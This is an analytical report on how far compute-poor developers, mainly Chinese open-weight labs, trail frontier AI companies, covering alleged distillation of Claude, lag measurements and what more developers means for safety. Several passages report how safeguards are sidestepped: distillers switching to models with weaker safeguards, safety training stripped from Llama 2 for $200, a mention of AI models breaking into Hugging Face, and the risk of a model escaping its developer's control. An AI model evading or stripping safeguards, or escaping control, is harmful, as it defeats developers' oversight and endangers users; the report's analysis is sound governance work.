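| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
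| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | – | – | – |

SenseTime has no figure because, according to Anthropic, it bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The counts cover different periods and include only the traffic that Anthropic detected.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If this is right, some people who thought they were judging Moonshot's Kimi were actually judging Claude. Anyone who downloaded Kimi's weights and ran them independently would not have been affected.

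In July, the Trump administration also accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers said there was no evidence for the claims about Kimi K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

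On 30 September, OpenAI made its own accusation of wide-scale distillation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement. Some independent evidence comes from a paper by eight researchers, described in The Stack, which suggests that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from American models and also implicates Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

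The accused companies were slow to respond. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusation, and Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment in June, according to Euronext. In late July, the Ukrainian news report *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026) still found no response from the companies.

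In September, China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

The ministry has a point about American companies. Gordon reports that Thinking Machines Lab used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its first model, Inkling. But Moonshot gives Kimi's weights away, while Anthropic accuses its rivals of using false identities to get a service it had refused to sell them.

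### Who pays for the followers' progress?

Anthropic told the senators in its letter that distillation turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", according to Lawfare. There is a good argument for this, because the price of an answer covers only a tiny part of what it cost to develop the model that wrote it. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price of output from Anthropic's Fable 5, this would cost $5 million, or less than 4% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. Anthropic also says some of the accounts used for distillation relied on stolen payment cards.

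CNAS adds that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to run such large campaigns if they gained nothing. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". China also has few firms that sell expert-written data and training environments, so its developers must get them elsewhere.

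Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, makes the best case for the Chinese developers' own work in *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026. He accepts that Chinese companies train on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, but thinks it matters less as more of the training shifts to RL. A large RL run involves tens of millions of attempts, and using a leading model to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. Distillation is also not simple. Researchers have repeatedly found that the strongest model is not the best teacher, and one of the best open collections of reasoning examples comes from an old 32-billion-parameter model. Nobody has caught up with Kimi or GLM by training on their outputs, as anyone could if distillation were enough.

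Lambert offers other explanations for the low costs. Chinese developers have gained access to more chips, including some outside China, and have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more chips for research. An engineer at Moonshot told Lambert that it helps to aim only at catching up, which is also a way of depending on the leaders.

The amounts of data partly support Lambert's argument about RL. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report included grading tasks, but even if all of them had been grading, they would have covered less than 1% of a run with 20 million attempts. The figures Anthropic published two months after the podcast weaken the argument. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges outnumber the attempts in such a run, although one long task can take many exchanges.

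However, volume does not track quality. Anthropic's counts for Alibaba are about 44 times its counts for Z.ai, yet Lambert placed Z.ai and Moonshot at the front of the open-weight developers, with Alibaba slightly behind. Even allowing for the different periods, this suggests that something besides access to Claude separates the best Chinese developers from the rest.

The two explanations probably apply to different stages of training. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the first three companies' exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is 1 to 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, so the exchanges could not have replaced pre-training, where DeepSeek's savings are well documented. They are ample for post-training, and Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. A follower's reported training cost therefore fairly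 reflects its spending on computing but omits part of what it took to produce the model's most advanced skills.

The models' behaviour isn't enough to tell how much followers depend on the leaders' work. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. Distillation could explain why Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, but so could their developers putting more work into useful skills. CNAS notes that a proper test would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

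### What happens when leaders restrict access

Banning accounts has had limited success. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

Anthropic has since made Claude's outputs less useful for training. The measures it lists include showing a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, detecting and blocking suspicious requests, and asking some customers to prove who they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to cooperate against distillation.

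Z.ai tried to train on Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. A follower can use whichever strong model has the weakest safeguards, so one company's safeguards achieve little unless the others match them.

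Withholding a model from the public works better. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to selected organisations, and it has seen no attempts to distil them. But a company that sells its best model to few customers gives up revenue, and it still has to offer the public a good model. Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, in Moonshot's own tests in July, months before analysts had expected a Chinese model at that level.

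Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation as of June 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026). In April, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish companies that practise it.

If the leaders cut off access completely, followers would lose a saving of perhaps several-fold. The loss would be gradual, because Chinese developers can also learn from one another's open models, including any that had already picked up a leader's skills. They could also buy more of their training data, and Lambert had heard by July that new companies in China were starting to sell it. Restrictions on access would not stop them from copying published methods.

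Leaders that keep their best models to themselves can still use them for research. Ho expects this to speed up the leaders' work more than their rivals', which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

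## How far behind the leaders are developers with less compute?

On broad measures of capability, the best models from developers with less compute were about three to six months behind the leaders' public models in 2025 and 2026. On tests with unpublished questions, they were usually six to ten months behind. Both lags are shorter than the 14 months in the earlier example, where a rival had equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's budget.

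Researchers rarely sort developers by budget. They compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 these two comparisons mostly covered the same few companies, because three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, made the strongest open-weight models. But Meta, an American company with a very large budget, released its Llama models with open weights, and Alibaba, a Chinese company, keeps some of its best models closed.

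### How to measure a lag

To say how long ago the leaders reached a follower's level, researchers need one scale for models of different dates. A single test won't do, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many tests. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives a plain account of how it works. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

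score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 142 should score 17% and a model at 158 should score 83%. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match models' actual scores as closely as possible. This way, models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, and nobody has to choose how much each benchmark counts.

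On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Scores change slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data and recalculates them. The score for OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from about 144 in October 2025 to 147 in May 2026.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's May figures. GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 that November. The leaders passed K2.6's level between those two releases, so K2.6 was five to eight months behind. Much of the disagreement over lags comes from how people handle such intervals. Some count from the leading model that scored just above the follower, which gives a shorter lag, some from the one just below, and others fit a smooth line through the leaders' scores.

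All of these measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level. Estimating how long the follower will take to match today's best model requires a forecast. The two times are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. If a follower is 8 points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year, the leader was at the follower's level about seven months ago. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need almost ten months to reach the leader's present level.

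### The estimates so far

From January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 ECI points, behind the best models of any kind, according to Epoch AI. From January to May 2026 the average was four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

The four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models. For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring it to have the higher score outright raises the average lag to six months. That is closer to the lag implied by the 8-point gap. Epoch AI calculates that the leading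 score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI found that every frontier model in that period was American. The Chinese lag is longer than the lag for open-weight models overall, partly because Meta had stronger open-weight models than any Chinese developer until about mid-2024.

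Other groups have used their own tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, and later GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measures hacking skills. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Epoch AI's more specialised estimates come from its *Open-weight models*.

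| Follower | Date | What the tests covered | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Five fields, some private tests | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Four fields, one private test | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Best open-weight models | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months | Epoch AI |
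| GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

GLM-5.2's lag ranges from just over three months to nearly seven across tests, so the choice of test affects the estimate at least as much as the date does.

### How much less compute did the followers use?

Epoch AI's table of ECI scores also includes training compute for some models. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

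| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4×10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 six and a half months later with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its level of performance, so GPT-5 is the fairer comparison. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute.

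General progress can't explain all of that. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of only 1.7 in six months. The remaining factor of nearly seven must have other causes, such as methods particular to Moonshot, distillation, or an overestimate of GPT-5's compute. The benchmarks may also overstate K2.5's capability.

### Do public benchmarks flatter the followers?

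Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train on them, by accident or on purpose, or build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because the developers of open-weight models put more effort into public ones.

One way to estimate the lag is to measure, on each benchmark, the time between a closed model first passing a certain score, such as 40%, and an open-weight model passing it. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 of these intervals, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

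Some of this difference may come from the testing. To keep their questions private, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Testers also run more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to pass a test early by luck. Both problems make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers. V4 was about level with models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but with the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's tests. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it didn't pick them for their results. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

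| Test | Available to developers? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |

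V4 does much worse on the private tests, but also on the public hacking test, so the tests' secrecy can't fully explain the gap. The first three tests are nearly too easy for these models, which makes the differences in their scores smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3%. The gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 was three percentage points in contest maths and 34 on PortBench.

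CAISI combined the results with a method similar to the ECI's, but applied it to individual questions and gave each field equal weight. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. On this scale, a score 400 points higher means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 14 times V4's.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8.

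All these estimates also leave out models that the leaders have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until April, and the public didn't get Fable 5 until June. A lag measured from public releases therefore understates the gap between the companies' research by some months. Such delays aren't new, though. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis study by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Delays alone therefore can't explain why followers seem closer now than in 2023.

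### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to the leaders than any earlier open-weight model. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and called it the largest open-weight model in the world. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Anyone may download K3, but few people can run it at home, because storing its parameters at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes, the full memory of 35 H100 chips, and processing text takes more.

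If the model is a mixture of experts, as earlier Kimi models are, its size isn't enough to estimate how much compute it took to train. K2.5 is the newest Kimi model with a compute estimate in Epoch AI's May table.

In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. All three rival models were less than two months old. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or the use of software tools, and that none tested long documents, hacking or advanced mathematics.

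Independent results for K3 varied widely. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and scaling01 calculated that this put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that some analysts thought K3 could reduce China's lag to "weeks". But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. From the first benchmark results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. This implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, similar to the lags of earlier open-weight models.

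K3 was furthest behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the British and American institutes. One test gave each model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and scored how far it got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In an earlier run of this test by CAISI, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 57% and GLM-5.2 had scored 21%. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 on average, and K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is with what those models can do, not what their customers get.

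*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the announcement because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the parameters let other companies serve the model on their own chips, so a developer with little compute can still reach many users.

Fable 5 had an ECI of about 160 in June, and in November Epoch AI put Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The leaders had gained 14 points in five months, as much as in an average year since 2024. K3 was now more than 18 points behind the best model, but the lag was still only about nine months, since the leaders had passed K3's level in February.

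By December, Moonshot had an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It reached the level of a closed American model on the Progress Index within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On the Artificial Analysis index, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, whereas GLM-5.2 had been 9 points behind Fable 5 in June. The followers may therefore have stayed about the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grew.

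### The case that followers are catching up faster

Cloutier and colleagues think that the gap repeatedly opens when a leader finds a new method and closes when the others work out what it did and copy it. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose the benchmarks that mattered in each, and ran most of the tests themselves. They set the score of each era's best model to 100 on every benchmark, averaged the results, and then measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era.

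| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated version), May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The time roughly halved with each era. The first gap was also much wider, at 35.8 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, compared with 12.1 between o1 and the original R1.

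Three cases are not many, and the result for the last depends on which model is the starting point. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. The measure also tracks only how long followers take to match the first model of each era, so they can do that sooner and still be just as far behind the leaders' newest model. In the third era, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first.

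Cloutier and colleagues report that K3 beats Fable 5 on their combined score, but that SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

Judged by when models reach the same scores on single benchmarks, the lag has instead grown since January 2025. It was shortest then, when R1 passed several scores about four months after an early version of o1 had. On hacking tests, AISI found that the lag fell from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. But it cautioned that the followers had matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances it had ever measured.

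### The case that the gap will widen

Limited access to the best chips is the simplest reason to expect a longer lag. In late November, Ahmed (2026) argued in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. Chinese developers raised far more money in 2026 than in 2025, but the money helps less if they can't buy the best chips.

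If the leaders' training compute grew fourfold each year, the followers' grew only twofold, and everyone's methods became three times as efficient each year, the followers' lag would grow by roughly three months a year. That is a real disadvantage, but it would take years for the leaders to get too far ahead to catch.

AI-assisted research could widen the gap much faster. If models do much of the work of improving models, the developers with the best models and the most chips to run them will make the fastest progress.

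The next table shows what would happen if AI-assisted research doubled the leader's speed while a follower that started 8 points behind kept gaining 14 points a year.

| | At the start | A year later, leader still gaining 14 points a year | A year later, leader gaining 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| Lag looking back | 7 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| Lag looking forward | 7 months | 7 months | 19 months |

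The usual measure of the lag would barely reflect the change. After a year, the follower would be only two or three months further behind by that measure, but the follower would need more than a year and a half to reach the leader's current model.

scaling01's forecasts from July already differed in this way. K3 was about five months behind looking back, but the trend for Chinese models would not reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone would get there in late December 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same kind of extrapolation had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. Two indices that imply such different futures are a good reason not to trust either trend very far.

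AI-assisted research also helps followers, who can use their own models and any public model they can access to write code and run experiments. A leader gains a lasting advantage only from models it keeps to itself, or from having enough chips to run far more copies than followers can.

Fable 5.2 is a clear test of these arguments. If followers take as long to catch up as they usually have, an open-weight model should match Fable 5.2's ECI score between the spring and summer of 2027.

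## What does the outcome mean for the number of developers who must get safety right?

Some researchers thought high computing costs had a safety advantage. If only a few developers can afford to build a dangerous AI system, only those few have to be careful, governments can monitor them, and the developers have a better chance of agreeing on limits. This argument still applies to the newest capabilities, but not for long, because developers who spend less now match them within months.

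### The safety case for few developers

Sastry and colleagues made this case most fully in February 2024. They argued that computing power is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people). Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much space and power. The owner of a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Regulators can count chips and look up their speed. TSMC also makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines that only ASML makes.

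A government could therefore require cloud companies to identify their largest customers and report very large training runs. It would have few developers to watch, since Sastry and colleagues counted "only tens of organizations" at the frontier. They thought a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, more than any university lab or start-up could afford. But they based that figure on GPT-4's training compute, which is a fifth of that amount, and the same assumptions give about $520 million for 10²⁶ operations. At 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a 10²⁶ run would cost about $160 million. At least one start-up could afford that, since Safe Superintelligence had raised many times as much before it had anything to sell.

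Agreements are also easier to reach when there are fewer developers. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of joining a pause, the chance that all of them join is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten.

### The worry about concentrated power

Sastry and colleagues also take seriously the opposite worry, that whoever controls most of the computing power could use it to suppress dissent or entrench existing inequalities, and that large companies might bend regulation to their own ends. They discuss the option of a single international project to build frontier models, similar to the physics laboratory CERN. It might ease an arms race between countries, but in the worst case it could help an oppressive government monopolise the technology.

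*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a recent example of dependence on a few suppliers. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost access.

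Both camps could cite this case. Because one company controlled a worrying capability, the American government could halt access to it at short notice, and users abroad had no say. Having more developers would make users less dependent on a single company, but would also increase the number of developers who could make a serious mistake.

### How the risk grows with the number of developers

Suppose that over some period each of n developers independently has a probability p of making a catastrophic error. Each avoids one with probability 1 − p, so they all avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one catastrophic error is therefore

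1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, three developers give a risk of about 6% and ten give about 18%.

| Each developer's risk | 1 developer | 3 developers | 10 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 16.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% | 45.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 78.5% |

Greater care can make up for a larger number of developers, but ten developers would each have to cut their risk by more than two-thirds, from 2% to about 0.6%, to be as safe together as three developers at 2%.

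Developers don't all have the same p, so how much an extra developer adds to the total risk depends on its own p. Adding one reckless developer with a 10% risk to three at 2% raises the total from 6% to 15%. Adding seven very careful ones at 0.2% raises it only to about 7%. A regulator who could only count developers would wrongly conclude that the seven add more risk than the one.

Their errors aren't independent either, because followers copy the leaders' methods and train on their models' outputs. One hidden flaw could therefore affect many developers at once. If each of ten developers has a 2% risk of failure, the risk that at least one fails is between 2% and 20%, however their errors are related. If all ten fail together or not at all, it is 2%, the same as for one developer.

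The number of developers can also change p itself. Competition may push companies to release models before testing them properly. If having ten competitors raised each one's risk from 2% to 3%, the total risk would be 26%. But developers can also learn from one another's failures if they hear about them. Nobody has measured p or these effects, so the formula can show why the number of developers matters but can't estimate the actual danger.

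### Who gets there first, and who gets there within a year

The number of developers who must get safety right depends on whether a dangerous capability is new or already spreading. The access and performance effects that Pilz, Heim and Brown described apply to dangerous capabilities too, so the largest developers will usually reach one first and others will follow. Pilz and colleagues concluded that overseeing the largest developers would address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

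The five developers with the most computing capacity at the end of 2025 could reach a new capability first, though that count is generous because it includes Meta, which was still trying to catch up. Within a year, at least Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would probably reach it too, and adding Alibaba and MiniMax brings the total to ten. If each developer has a 2% chance of getting safety wrong, the risk that at least one does rises from about 10% with five developers to 18% with ten.

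The leaders have to find dangers that nobody has seen before, and Pilz and colleagues warn that they may miss some until after a model's release. Followers can know what to test for if the leaders have published what they found. Every developer who trains a sufficiently capable model has to prevent accidents during development, such as the model escaping the developer's control. Misuse depends more on who can use the model and with what safeguards, and one developer that gives a dangerous model to everyone can undo the precautions of the rest.

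### What defenders can do with a few months

The lag of roughly three to ten months between leaders and followers gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time". Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. The model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and weak safeguards.

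Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others also rated GLM-5.3 highly. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry of Epoch AI, 2026) found that it was the strongest open-weight model at hacking, though behind the leading models. The security firm Irregular reached a similar conclusion, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

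Finding a flaw early helps only if the fix reaches users in time. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Defenders therefore also have to deliver fixes faster.

The time available can also be shorter than the lag. If followers are six months behind, and the leader takes two months to recognise a danger and bring in defenders, only four months remain. The leader can gain time by warning defenders before it releases the model. Regulators can rarely pass a law in a few months, so they need the power to demand tests and information before a dangerous capability appears. Pilz and colleagues recommended setting up such information-sharing in advance.

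Some threats are much harder to prepare for. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leading developer's better model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Against such threats, a six-month lead might give little protection, and preventing the capability from spreading would matter more.

### What changes once the weights are public

A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor its use, ban customers and withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses these options, because people can keep copies and run them privately. People can also remove the model's safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

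After an open release, everyone with a copy of the model and the means to run it must behave well, not just the developers. That is fewer people than can download it, since running a large model for many users takes many expensive chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that governments can intervene even after a release by regulating access to those chips. But an attacker who needs only a few answers does not need a large data centre.

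Open weights also help defenders, who can run a model without sending private data to another company and without the risk that a government cuts off their access overnight. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated. He thinks attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

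Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that if Mythos had become open-weight in April, the result would have been more like an acceleration of existing risks than a step change. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits this claim after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. He still largely stands by it but says he is nervous. He expects an expensive period of repairs and points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. His argument is fairly persuasive about the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release, but we can't tell from those weeks what a much stronger open-weight model would do.

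### Rules that use training compute

Lawmakers have used training compute as a rough sign of which models could be dangerous. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10²⁶ for its reporting requirements. Such thresholds are useful because, before there is a model to test, developers already know roughly how much compute they will use to train it.

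But as developers spend more, many more models cross any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The projection extrapolates from past trends in spending, chip performance and the number of models.

| Scenario | Above 10²⁶ by 2027 | Above 10²⁶ by 2030 | New models near the largest run in 2030 |
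|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

The last column counts models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. In the median scenario there are only 11, so a regulator interested only in the frontier could keep its task manageable by raising the threshold regularly. These are counts of models, and one developer may train several. They also treat a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. A law that covered each version separately would apply to more models.

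Better methods create the opposite problem by letting capable models stay below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2025 will take about 1.1×10²⁵ at the start of 2027 and less than 4×10²⁴ a year later, well under the EU's threshold. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, this has already happened with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4 using a little over half the compute of the EU's threshold.

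Raising the threshold would exempt more models like K2.5, while lowering it would cover them along with many models that pose little danger. A regulator could avoid this choice by testing capabilities directly and using compute mainly to decide which developers to question before they train.

Developers might also split a training run among several cloud companies so that none sees a job large enough to report. Kryś and colleagues warn that newer training methods make this easier by reducing communication between distant groups of chips, often by as much as a factor of 500. Start-ups have already used such methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. These models are small, and the largest companies can adopt the same methods, so Kryś and colleagues expect those companies to stay ahead. They worry instead that smaller developers will become harder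 to detect.

### Are the richest developers the most careful?

The argument that high costs improve safety assumes that the few developers who can afford them will also be careful. But high costs select only for access to capital. xAI reached the frontier in under two years by spending heavily, and a company's ability to raise money and build data centres quickly doesn't show how well it handles risk.

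A rich company may be more likely to get safety right because it can afford large safety teams, has more to lose in court, and is easier for a regulator to find. SaferAI's tests fit this expectation. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test. Z.ai had also not published a safety framework for GLM-5.2.

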